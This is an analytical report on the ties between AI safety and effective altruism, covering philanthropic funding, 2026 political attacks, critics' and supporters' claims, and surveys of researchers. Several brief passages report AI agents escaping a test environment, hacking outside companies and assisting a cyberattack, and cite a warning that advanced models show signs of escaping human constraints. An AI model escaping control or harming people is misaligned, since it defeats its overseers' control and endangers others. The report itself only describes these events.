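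Sums this small would not replace Coefficient Giving's grants, though governments can give much more, as Canada and Germany did for Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Older foundations also have money for AI. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* describes Humanity AI, a coalition that treats both automated lending decisions and the alignment of the most advanced models as security issues. Whether its $500 million counts as AI safety funding depends on where one draws the line between AI ethics and AI safety, as it does when counting safety papers.

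### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving (2025) explained its change of name from Open Philanthropy as part of a plan to work with more donors. The old name had never mentioned effective altruism. The organisation turned its programmes into funds that others can support, and offered to help people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. It still chooses causes by effective altruism's three tests: importance, neglectedness and tractability. In 2025 roughly four fifths of its total of over $1 billion still came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and other donors supplied over $200 million.

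In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that the EA label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point". He said that many of his staff come from outside the movement, such as a vaccine developer who simply wants better vaccines. He also said that Coefficient Giving still funds much of EA's infrastructure and that the movement's goal remains "pretty core" to its work.

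*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It is moving quickly partly because its leaders increasingly believe that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and partly because they expect a wave of new donations and want organisations to be large enough to spend the money well.

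Coefficient Giving does not publish AI's share of its spending, but its other figures give an estimate:

- For 2025, $351 million out of a little over $1 billion is about a third.
- For 2024, the total follows from Berger's statement that giving rose by over 50% in 2025. Dividing $1 billion by 1.5 gives about $670 million, of which $168 million is a quarter.
- For 2026, Smith's forecast of $2 billion in total would make AI's share about half. That total looks too low. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports a gift in July which, added to more than $1 billion for AI and over $150 million for biosecurity, already exceeds it. AI's share is probably somewhat below half.

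These grants support a wide range of people. The funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist at the AI Security Institute. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, got an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control, is to receive over $70 million in two years. OpenAI called Redwood in to help analyse a break-in by AI agents at the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger says that Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

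A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. A few employees can therefore decide which lines of research expand, whether or not the researchers are interested in EA.

### Donors from the AI companies

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough estimates for eleven philanthropic funders. The table shows the six that expect to give the most in 2026, excluding one new fund.

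| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Adviser to large donors, with early support from Open Philanthropy |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Swiss nonprofit |
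| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three quarters of the eleven funders' combined total in 2025 and a little over half in 2026, even though its own giving more than doubles. The total double-counts money that one funder gives to another, and it leaves out governments and companies. The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences are the funders in the table most clearly outside EA. Their combined share would rise from about 2% to about 15%, nearly all because of the OpenAI Foundation, whose figure is also the least certain. The Bulletin estimated that figure from $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes.

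EA institutions are also moving further into AI. In August 2026 EA Funds (2026), which has kept the movement's name, announced a Transformative AI Fund that anyone can apply to at any time. It argued that large donors can support established organisations only if someone has first given those organisations small grants to get started.

Anthropic's staff could soon change these proportions. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the opening price. That is sixteen times what Coefficient Giving has ever given away. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund.

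At least two of the founders have an outlook that resembles EA's. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which charitable causes "could do the most good". That is a shared value at most, and it doesn't show what either will fund. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for some of the money. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

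Smith calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for this wealth. Berger answered that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that nobody knows how much these donors will give, because they are separate individuals. If they fund AI safety on a large scale, the income of many groups that test or criticise Anthropic's models will depend on the company's share price.

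## What officials, critics and journalists say about the link

In September 2026 the Trump administration made AI safety's ties to effective altruism a political issue. Officials and writers who shared their view argued that fear of advanced AI was the project of one movement. They mixed conclusions about coordination and motive with records of grants, jobs and donations, which are much easier for anyone to check.

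### The administration's attacks

The first attack came in February 2026, during a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon demanded access for every lawful purpose. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote on X that Anthropic had used the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to try to "strong-arm the United States military into submission". In the full post, copied into the EA Forum thread *Department of War*, he also used the phrase "defective altruism" and ordered that the company be designated a supply-chain risk. Forlini quotes Hegseth alongside officials who spoke in September, but a court order quoted in Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) dates his directive to 27 February.

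Hegseth gave no evidence that Anthropic's terms came from the movement. The federal judge in California who blocked his measures in March described the company's conduct as "overt positions taken during contract negotiations". In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, an argument that doesn't depend on the company's philosophy. A commenter in the forum thread wrote that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons only because the technology was not yet reliable, a view many engineers with no interest in EA would share.

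Some effective altruists were happy to accept the link, though they had no more evidence for it than Hegseth did. One wrote in the thread that they had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement, and another called Anthropic the "most EA leaning AI company".

The September campaign followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and calls by several company chiefs to slow development. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology" that he found "pretty dystopian", Scribner reported. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

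David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, argued that EA-linked organisations belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose demands for regulation could make the United States less competitive. Grant records show that EA-linked donors, above all Coefficient Giving, fund much of the field's charitable work. Sacks also implies that alarm about AI exists largely because of this network, but the records can't settle that, because donors usually look for people who already share their concerns.

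Later that month a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who is not on the White House staff. The adviser claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline", accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built its network. Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, but that does not show that either sibling built the movement, and both have denied belonging to it. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without connecting any of them directly to Dario Amodei.

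The officials' own motives also have to be partly inferred. Forlini suggests that opponents of regulation attack EA to discredit worry about AI before Congress can turn it into law. That fits the administration's stated policy, but personal dislike also seems to play some part. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because, one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird".

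### The Stanford Review investigation

The most detailed allegation of coordination is Wang (2026), *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. It alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed AI slowdown. Wang's account starts on 21 July, when OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had escaped from a test environment. Two days later in Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development.

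Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. The table sorts the main connections Wang found by type of EA tie.

| Person or body | On the public record | EA tie |
|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley, Guidelight | EA Forum account since 2015, talk at an EA Global conference in 2016, director at Longview Philanthropy 2024–2025, adviser to an institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | Community participation and funding |
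| Steven Adler, Guidelight | Former job at the Roots of Progress Institute, gift to a political committee funded largely with Anthropic's money | None shown |
| Encode AI | Support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn's grant-maker | Funding |
| Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte | Anthropic first or second among their campaign contributors | None shown |

Hedley has longstanding ties to effective altruism, but other links are weaker than they look. Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022, well before Hedley became a director at Longview. He also calls the founder of the institute where Adler used to work a "fellow effective altruist" without giving evidence, and the institute's purpose is to promote technological progress. American companies may not give money directly to candidates for Congress, and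 rankings of the two legislators' contributors add up gifts from a company's employees and its political committee.

Shared donors are also weak evidence of a plan, because EA-linked donors provide so much of the field's charitable money. If three quarters of AI safety nonprofits had such a donor, two nonprofits picked at random would both have one about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), even without any coordination.

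The speed of events doesn't prove much either. Obernolte's bill was a revision of an earlier one, and Lieu openly cited the escape as a reason for his in a press release. Politicians and campaigners often use an incident to promote a law they already wanted. Wang would have a much stronger case with messages from before 21 July in which the organisers planned the campaign.

The alarm also seems to have spread beyond people hired to work on safety. In 2025 Stephen McAleese counted only about 70 full-time safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Even if company safety teams have grown several times over since then, most of the 1,300 signatories probably do other work, though some of them may be effective altruists.

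Goertzel reached a conclusion like Wang's about Coxon. He called Coxon's resignation part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy", but also thought Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Both could be true, since having help with publicity would not mean that anyone had manufactured the fear.

### Critics outside the administration

*EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) defines the movement by its ideas, which avoids arguments about who belongs to it. Rao, a blogger who has been close to the rationalist community for nearly twenty years and has friends in it, describes an "EA formation" that includes philanthropy, longtermism, AI safety, parts of the AI industry, and anyone who has absorbed its methods and acts on them. He thinks these people are good at expressing uncertainty within a model, for example by lowering their confidence from 80% to 60%, but bad at doubting the model itself. He says they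 rarely question their assumptions about what counts as valuable or who is entitled to set priorities.

Rao's definition treats the link as one of shared values, so it includes influence that a search of grants and jobs would miss. It also makes the claim that AI safety is an EA project almost impossible to refute, because anyone who ranks risks by scale might count as part of the formation, wherever they learned to do so.

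Other critics make the opposite complaint to Sacks's. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants "humanists" to lead instead. Jacob Davis, writing from the left in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Torres expects Anthropic's stock market listing to bring EA billions of dollars, and finds that alarming.

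Sacks and Williams can both find examples, because some people from the movement work at Anthropic while others, such as Holly Elmore, campaign against the company. That division makes a single plan less likely, though one faction could still coordinate. Hostility to EA among people who study existential risk also goes back years. Torres recalls a colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge saying in 2019 that effective altruism "is the devil". This is only one remark, but the speaker worked on the risks that officials now treat as an EA obsession.

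### The movement's replies

Effective altruists mostly answered that their movement is about much more than AI. The news agency AFP interviewed several of them for eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He said global health had received much more money for many years. The gap has probably narrowed as Coefficient Giving's AI grants have grown.

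Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, made the same case at greater length. She discovered the movement as an American diplomat in West Africa and flew to California for its 2017 conference. Her examples include GiveWell's charities, which have saved an estimated 340,000 lives, campaigns against lead paint, and early funding for groups that want more housing built. She also cites support for banning the pesticides most often used in suicides. Similar bans in Sri Lanka cut suicides by about 70%.

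These examples rebut the charge that effective altruists care only about AI, but not the charge that AI safety is an EA project, because a small part of a large movement can make up most of a small field. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 effective altruists work on AI safety, in a field of 2,500 people. Only a fifth of effective altruists would work on AI safety, but they would make up four fifths of the field.

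Olvera writes that AI safety now has its own training routes, that many newcomers join because they care about AI rather than EA, and that it is in practice "becoming a separate movement". Most of the people she knows in the field work on concrete matters such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls, and many would rather not be called "AI safety". This is one well-connected person's impression, with no count behind it. She also says that such research makes up much of Coefficient Giving's AI grants, so many of these people probably have a funding tie to EA even though they never joined it.

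Olvera calls the "doomers", people who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity, a loud minority. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which William MacAskill found disappointing, shares their outlook. She suspects that more of them privately believe in a smaller chance and express certainty to spur people to act. But someone can reject the bleakest forecast and still be very worried. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which is well below 50%, and Trump would presumably dismiss that estimate too.

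Shanil Wijesinghe, whom AFP met at EA Global, called EA "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". He meant this as a reply to people who see effective altruists as all alike, but his description comes close to Rao's definition. If values define the movement, critics have some reason to include people who never call themselves effective altruists.

Some supporters of effective altruism credit it with at least as much influence as its critics do. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP that without the EA pioneers nobody would take AI risk very seriously even today. Peter Singer, whose essay on the drowning child helped inspire the movement, argued in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026) that effective altruists had inspired company leaders to call for a slower pace. Singer wants to credit EA for the warnings and Sacks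 wants to blame it for them, so both have a reason to make its role look large. Neither explains the concerns of people such as Shane Legg, who worried about AI before the movement had a name, or Yoshua Bengio, who says that ChatGPT changed his mind.

### Warnings from outside the movement

Several people who called for slower AI development in 2026 are unlikely to have been speaking for EA. Curi and Caputo name Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who spoke out after AI agents had hacked outside companies. Directors with EA ties had helped dismiss Altman in 2023.

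On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that countries must urgently agree on the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times reported that he wants the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027, and that he told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before.

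The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that the warning came from the AI Security Institute. When Liam Byrne, an MP, asked about companies that were beginning to use AI to improve AI without human involvement, Burnham read from a letter the institute had sent him the day before, in which its directors called the eventual extent of this process "highly uncertain". Burnham has no known tie to EA, but he was passing on his officials' advice, and some of their evidence came from METR, which began as a team inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. His remarks are therefore good evidence that the concern has spread to people outside the movement, but not that they reached it independently.

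A Chinese example is further removed from EA's money and social circles. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay may draw on Western writing about AI, but the idea of an intelligence explosion need not have come from effective altruists, because the statistician I. J. Good described one in 1965.

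Americans share the concern in large numbers, though pollsters have asked about it in different ways:

- AP-NORC asked in a poll published in October 2026 about the speed of AI development. 64% of adults thought it too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought it too slow.
- Quinnipiac asked in September whether people were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. According to Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned.
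- Politico asked about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Forlini reports that 63% thought it at least moderate.

These answers don't all express the same fear. Someone may think AI is developing too fast because they worry about jobs or electricity prices. "Somewhat concerned" covers people who seldom think about extinction, and a "moderate" risk could mean 1% to one respondent and 30% to another. Even so, 63% of American adults is more than 150 million people, and Singer puts the number of effective altruists worldwide in the tens of thousands, so almost none of the worried public can belong to the movement.

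Sacks could reply that EA-funded campaigners frightened the public, and the polls alone can't rule that out. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign against EA. But Coxon resigned and news broke of hacking by AI agents during the same weeks, so nobody can say how much the administration's campaign contributed.

The public's opinion of the movement itself is harder to judge. Singer cites The Economist for the claim that most people who are familiar with EA's principles support it. These people are probably not a fair sample of the public, since people who like a philosophy are more likely to have learned about it.

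### What a reputation changes

These accusations, replies and polls show how people see the field, not who works in it or where its ideas come from. But a reputation can affect who joins later and which organisations avoid the EA name.

Anthropic was keeping its distance from EA before the administration's attacks. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles on which the company trains its model Claude, said in 2025 that EA is "not a theme of the organization". The fraud at FTX might explain that earlier distance. By September 2026 the company also had a financial reason, because the attacks worried investors shortly before its shares went on sale.

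If the label becomes more of a liability, fewer people will describe themselves as effective altruists, even if they keep the same jobs, donors and opinions. A survey taken after September 2026 could therefore show EA shrinking within AI safety when people had only become less willing to admit the connection. The scrutiny could also lead more people to adopt the label. Robinson told AFP that the movement was "on an up right now", citing attendance at its New York conference in October, and said that the scrutiny had made people curious.

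Politics could also influence who enters the field. In February one commenter on the EA Forum warned that the movement had a "PR problem with basically half the American political spectrum", while others thought trying to please the administration would be futile or dangerous. Lieu and Obernolte come from opposite parties, and Forlini reports fears that attacks on EA could destroy the common ground on AI rules. A nonprofit that wants both parties to listen now has a good reason not to mention effective altruism on its website, regardless of who pays its staff.

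## Surveys of researchers and of effective altruists

Grant records and staff lists can show who paid for someone's training, but only the person can say what drew them to AI safety or whether they consider themselves an effective altruist. Several surveys cover parts of this. Most reached people through EA organisations or forums, and the most detailed date from 2024 or earlier.

### What people credited for their careers

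In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people about what had led them into the work it valued. Advisers had nominated people with promising careers in "longtermist priority work", which included AI risk, biosecurity and building up the EA community. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and 217 answered, a very high rate for a survey that probably took about three hours. It paid each respondent, or a charity they chose, $200. On average the respondents had first heard of EA ideas in 2015, so their answers describe an early generation.

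The survey asked people to name up to four factors, from inside or outside EA, that had most increased the good they expected to do. Open Philanthropy counted 867 answers and judged that about 45% to 50% clearly related to EA or "EA-adjacent" ideas and communities. Others were general, such as a supportive family or an open mind.

This does not mean that EA supplied half of the influence on people in AI safety. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people who knew EA ideas well or had a strong relationship with someone in the community, so the survey would have missed most people who entered the field without encountering EA. The survey's definition of "EA-adjacent" also covered longtermism and parts of rationalist thought, so an essay by Yudkowsky could count. Respondents also knew that a major funder would see their names alongside their answers.

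The funder ran a similar survey in 2023 with 329 respondents, some of whom were not yet in the field but were likely to enter it. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports the results. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds field-building. The table shows some of the influences that respondents listed, unprompted, among their top four.

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
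|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS, under its earlier name | 6 | 2% |

80,000 Hours and the conferences are part of effective altruism, but the largest category, university groups, could mean EA groups or AI safety groups. Bergal adds that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the field-building organisations themselves, and that people may have thought first of programmes the funder supports. The answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new.

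Citations of the survey can omit these caveats. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a careers guide from 2026, mentions a survey of "several hundred people in the field" in which over 60% credited a specific field-building project. It omits the survey's year and how the funder chose respondents. Bergal's figure is 60%, and it covers only projects her team was funding. A fifth of the respondents named 80,000 Hours, so the organization has an interest in the result.

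Bergal also interviewed nine people whose work she admires. Five describe the EA community or an EA group as part of their route into the field. One of them is Neel Nanda, who argued that newcomers do not need EA's moral philosophy to see the case for AI safety. He spent time with Cambridge's EA group and had a careers call with 80,000 Hours, though he first found EA and LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The other four interviewees mention an AI safety group at Harvard, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*. Bergal chose these people herself, so five out of nine can't be used to estimate the share in the field.

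She believes the EA route was much more common before 2023, and that more people now encounter AI safety directly. That matches the MIT organiser's account of student applications, but the 2023 survey came too early to test her view.

### What safety experts thought of the movement in 2023

In 2023 Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed AI safety experts about EA before the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of the movement's leaders. They sent the survey to 54 people at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy, and 19 (35%) answered. Eleven respondents worked on governance and eleven on technical problems, including three who did both.

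A majority agreed that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand. A majority also thought that engaging with EA, such as by attending its conferences, generally improves people's safety work. Fourteen people rated this effect, with a mean of 4.9 (standard deviation 1.0). Thirteen rated how colleagues outside EA who do important safety work view the movement. Their mean rating was 4.0, and the organisers describe the answers as evenly split between favourable and unfavourable, with several neutral.

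The published summary doesn't give the scale, but it probably had seven points. On a five-point scale, a mean of 4.9 would require nearly everyone to answer 5, and the standard deviation would be far below 1.0. A seven-point scale fits both results, because its midpoint is 4 and the answers with a mean of 4.0 were balanced. Rethink Priorities, a research group that surveyed the following year's forum, also refers to a seven-point scale when comparing the two years' answers to other questions about AI safety. The experts therefore probably rated EA's effect on people's work slightly less than one point above neutral, a mild endorsement.

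Even that mild endorsement is probably too favourable to EA, because the organisers could only invite people they knew. Suppose 100 safety researchers try the movement, and 50 find it useful while 50 do not. The first 50 keep going to conferences, where the centre's staff get to know 40 of them. The others drift away, and the staff know only 10 of them. If the staff surveyed the 50 researchers they know, 80% would be in favour, compared with 50% of the full 100. Justen and colleagues raise this problem, and advise treating the results as the views of experts whom experienced staff at the centre know well.

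The question's wording may also have favored EA, because it defined better work as work more likely to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Effective altruists often choose projects for that reason, which gives them an advantage over equally able researchers who care more about bias or fraud. About five respondents credited EA with good reasoning habits, taking risks seriously and sensible priorities. Some respondents complained that EA's reputation for "cultiness" did harm and that it steered promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive work.

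The majority for dropping the brand is more convincing, because it goes against the bias in the sample. The respondents were friendly enough with the movement to be on its staff's list, so they had little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of its name. But they answered about a year after FTX collapsed, when those drawbacks were unusually serious.

The respondents disagreed on whether field-builders should make some EA principles a core part of AI safety. They also disagreed on how much of the EA movement's money and talent should go to AI over the next year or two. They were told to assume that the current share was 30%, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%.

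The 2024 forum's survey covered a different group, the people who run EA organisations. All 25 respondents attended the forum, and the organisers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding. They agreed most strongly that AI safety needs many more people from outside the movement, as global health and animal welfare already have. In 2016, Karnofsky had also wanted the field to grow beyond EA. Respondents also favoured separate student groups and outreach that does not assume an EA framework. They were roughly split on promoting AI safety above other EA ideas, and support for this had fallen by more than one point since 2023. Rethink Priorities notes that a change in who was invited could explain the drop.

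### Alignment researchers and effective altruists compared

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers two surveys from 2024, one of about 125 alignment researchers and one of about 250 effective altruists. AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment, ran both. It recruited nearly all the participants through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible person. Alignment researchers needed a current grant to be eligible, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

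| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Most promising work | Testing models, interpretability | Global health, animal welfare, choosing causes and effective giving |
| Politically progressive | About 55% | About 80% |
| Men for each woman | Almost 9 | About 2 |
| Majority age | Under 30 | Over 30 |
| Involved for two years or more | About 40% | About 65% |

Both groups valued compassion highly and tradition little, and both were much more willing than most people to wait for a larger reward. Effective altruists scored higher than alignment researchers on compassion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Alignment researchers put more weight on liberty, meaning individual freedom and resistance to government control, but more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

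To keep the two samples apart, the company limited the EA survey to people who did not work on technical alignment. The published rules for the alignment survey did not exclude effective altruists, so that sample probably contains many of them. The comparison is therefore between people in technical alignment, with or without EA ties, and effective altruists who do other work. The EA survey's rule accounts for some of the difference in priorities, because it often removed the effective altruists most committed to AI.

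The recruitment method matters just as much, because an alignment researcher who never reads LessWrong had little chance of seeing the survey. Google DeepMind is missing from the list of employers that respondents chose to name. The sample may also include people who don't fit its label, since the $3,720 that the company donated on behalf of the alignment group corresponds to 93 eligible people, about three quarters of the 125.

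The alignment survey asked how the typical alignment researcher differs from, among others, "the typical EA/rationalist type". According to a language model's summary of the answers, respondents thought alignment researchers had more of a science and engineering background and more practical involvement with AI. This hints that some respondents see themselves as a separate group, although the question asked for differences. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), published on the company's own website, reports only the alignment survey, and its version of the question mentions only "the typical rationalist type". It doesn't explain the change or mention that the company had asked about EA.

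### How far the movement has turned to AI

The effective altruists AE Studio surveyed rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare, but expected other effective altruists to rate it above both. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be EA's primary focus. The company's headline was that effective altruists have "lukewarm views about longtermism".

A researcher on the EA Survey, the movement's regular survey of its own members, objected that in its much larger samples, people who worked for EA organisations or directly on a cause gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. AE Studio replied that the two surveys asked different things, since someone can call every cause "very promising" but has to choose when asked about resources. It later changed the headline on the EA Forum to say that effective altruists are not "collectively aligned" on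 the subject. Part of the disagreement is probably also due to AE Studio excluding people who work on alignment, whom the EA Survey included.

About 1,850 people answered the 2024 EA Survey's question on causes. About 70% of them called AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about the same share said this of global health and poverty. AI risks were the top priority for 35%, and global health and poverty for 30%. Global health was clearly ahead in 2015, and AI has risen steadily since.

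Priorities vary greatly with how involved people are in EA. Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged would give 38.9% of EA's resources to longtermist causes, a category that included global catastrophic risks, and 29.6% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to near-term help. Involvement may persuade people to care about AI, or people who care about other things may lose interest in a movement that talks about AI so much. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

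Between 2022 and 2024, the priority given to AI rose while agreement with longtermism fell by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. One reader asked why the survey grouped AI with longtermist causes when so many effective altruists expect danger within ten years. People who endorse longtermism still tend to rank AI higher. But the figures fit Zabel's argument that someone can worry about AI without first accepting longtermism, and suggest that this is becoming true within effective altruism too.

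How people find EA may strengthen its turn towards AI. 80,000 Hours, which now concentrates on AGI, introduced 15.8% of all respondents to the movement and 24.6% of the newest members. These figures somewhat overstate its role because 80,000 Hours also advertised the survey. Excluding the respondents it referred to the survey lowers the 15.8% to 11.5%.

None of these figures measures EA's share of the AI safety field, which also depends on how many other people work in it.

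### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The main newer surveys of safety researchers do not include EA ties in their published results or background questions. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about priorities for research on AI reliability and security. It recorded their jobs, type of employer, expertise and years of experience, and found that about half were academics and over a quarter were industry researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) had 93 respondents from AI safety and ethics. Its background questions covered their research areas, how often they worked with other areas, and their experience.

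The Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed leaders in the field in February 2026, before its Summit on Existential Security, and 59 people agreed to share their answers. The questions covered risk, dates for AGI and the use of resources. The median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%. One commenter objected that the invitations favoured people whose views were already close to EA's, and guessed that those invited represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. One of the organisers accepted the first point as fair. The survey could easily have asked about EA ties, but its sample would have overstated how common they are.

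MATS's alumni survey also did not ask about EA ties, and public opinion polls include too few safety researchers to help. No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of the whole field about those ties. The surveys that do ask about the movement sampled people close to it.

### What a better survey would need

A survey first needs a list of people that does not depend on who knows whom. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography that found the EA-rooted part of the field to be a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. If people in such a community pass the survey link to their friends, most respondents will come from that community.

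A survey team could instead combine three lists: the staff of safety organisations, such as those McAleese found; people who have published safety papers at the main machine learning conferences; and the safety teams at companies and government institutes. The team would need employers' help with the third. It would draw names at random from each list and correct for the greater chance of selecting people who appear on more than one. It would also have to decide whether to include AI ethics, and should publish results with and without it.

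The overlap between lists would give a new estimate of the field's size. Suppose that the first list has 1,000 staff at safety organisations, the second has 2,000 authors, and 400 people are on both. Then 40% of the staff are also authors. If 40% of everyone in the field are authors, the field has 5,000 people. Staff at safety organisations may publish more than other people in the field, in which case the total would be higher.

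About 400 random answers would be enough to measure a 25% share of effective altruists to within roughly four percentage points. A larger sample would not correct the estimate if effective altruists were more likely to reply. Suppose the team invites 200 effective altruists and 800 other people, and 60% of the effective altruists reply but only 30% of the others do. Effective altruists would then make up 120 of the 360 respondents, or 33%, when their true share is 20%. The team should therefore follow up people who ignore the first invitation, and check from public records whether they differ from those who answered. A university or national statistics office would be a better host than an EA organisation or Coefficient Giving, whose grants many respondents depend on.

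The questions should treat each kind of tie separately:

- Self-description: "Do you consider yourself an effective altruist?", followed by "Did you ever?"
- Community participation: whether the person has ever taken part in the movement, for instance by attending a conference, and whether they did so in the past year.
- Funding: who has paid for their training, stipend, research or salary. Many people will not know who funds their employer, so the team should also check donor lists.
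- Shared values: how they would divide a budget between risks of different sizes and probabilities, with no mention of EA.

Respondents should also give the year they began working on AI safety and what first interested them in it. Comparing those who started in 2018, 2022 and 2026 would test Bergal's impression that the EA route has become less common, though the earlier groups would be missing people who have since left the field.

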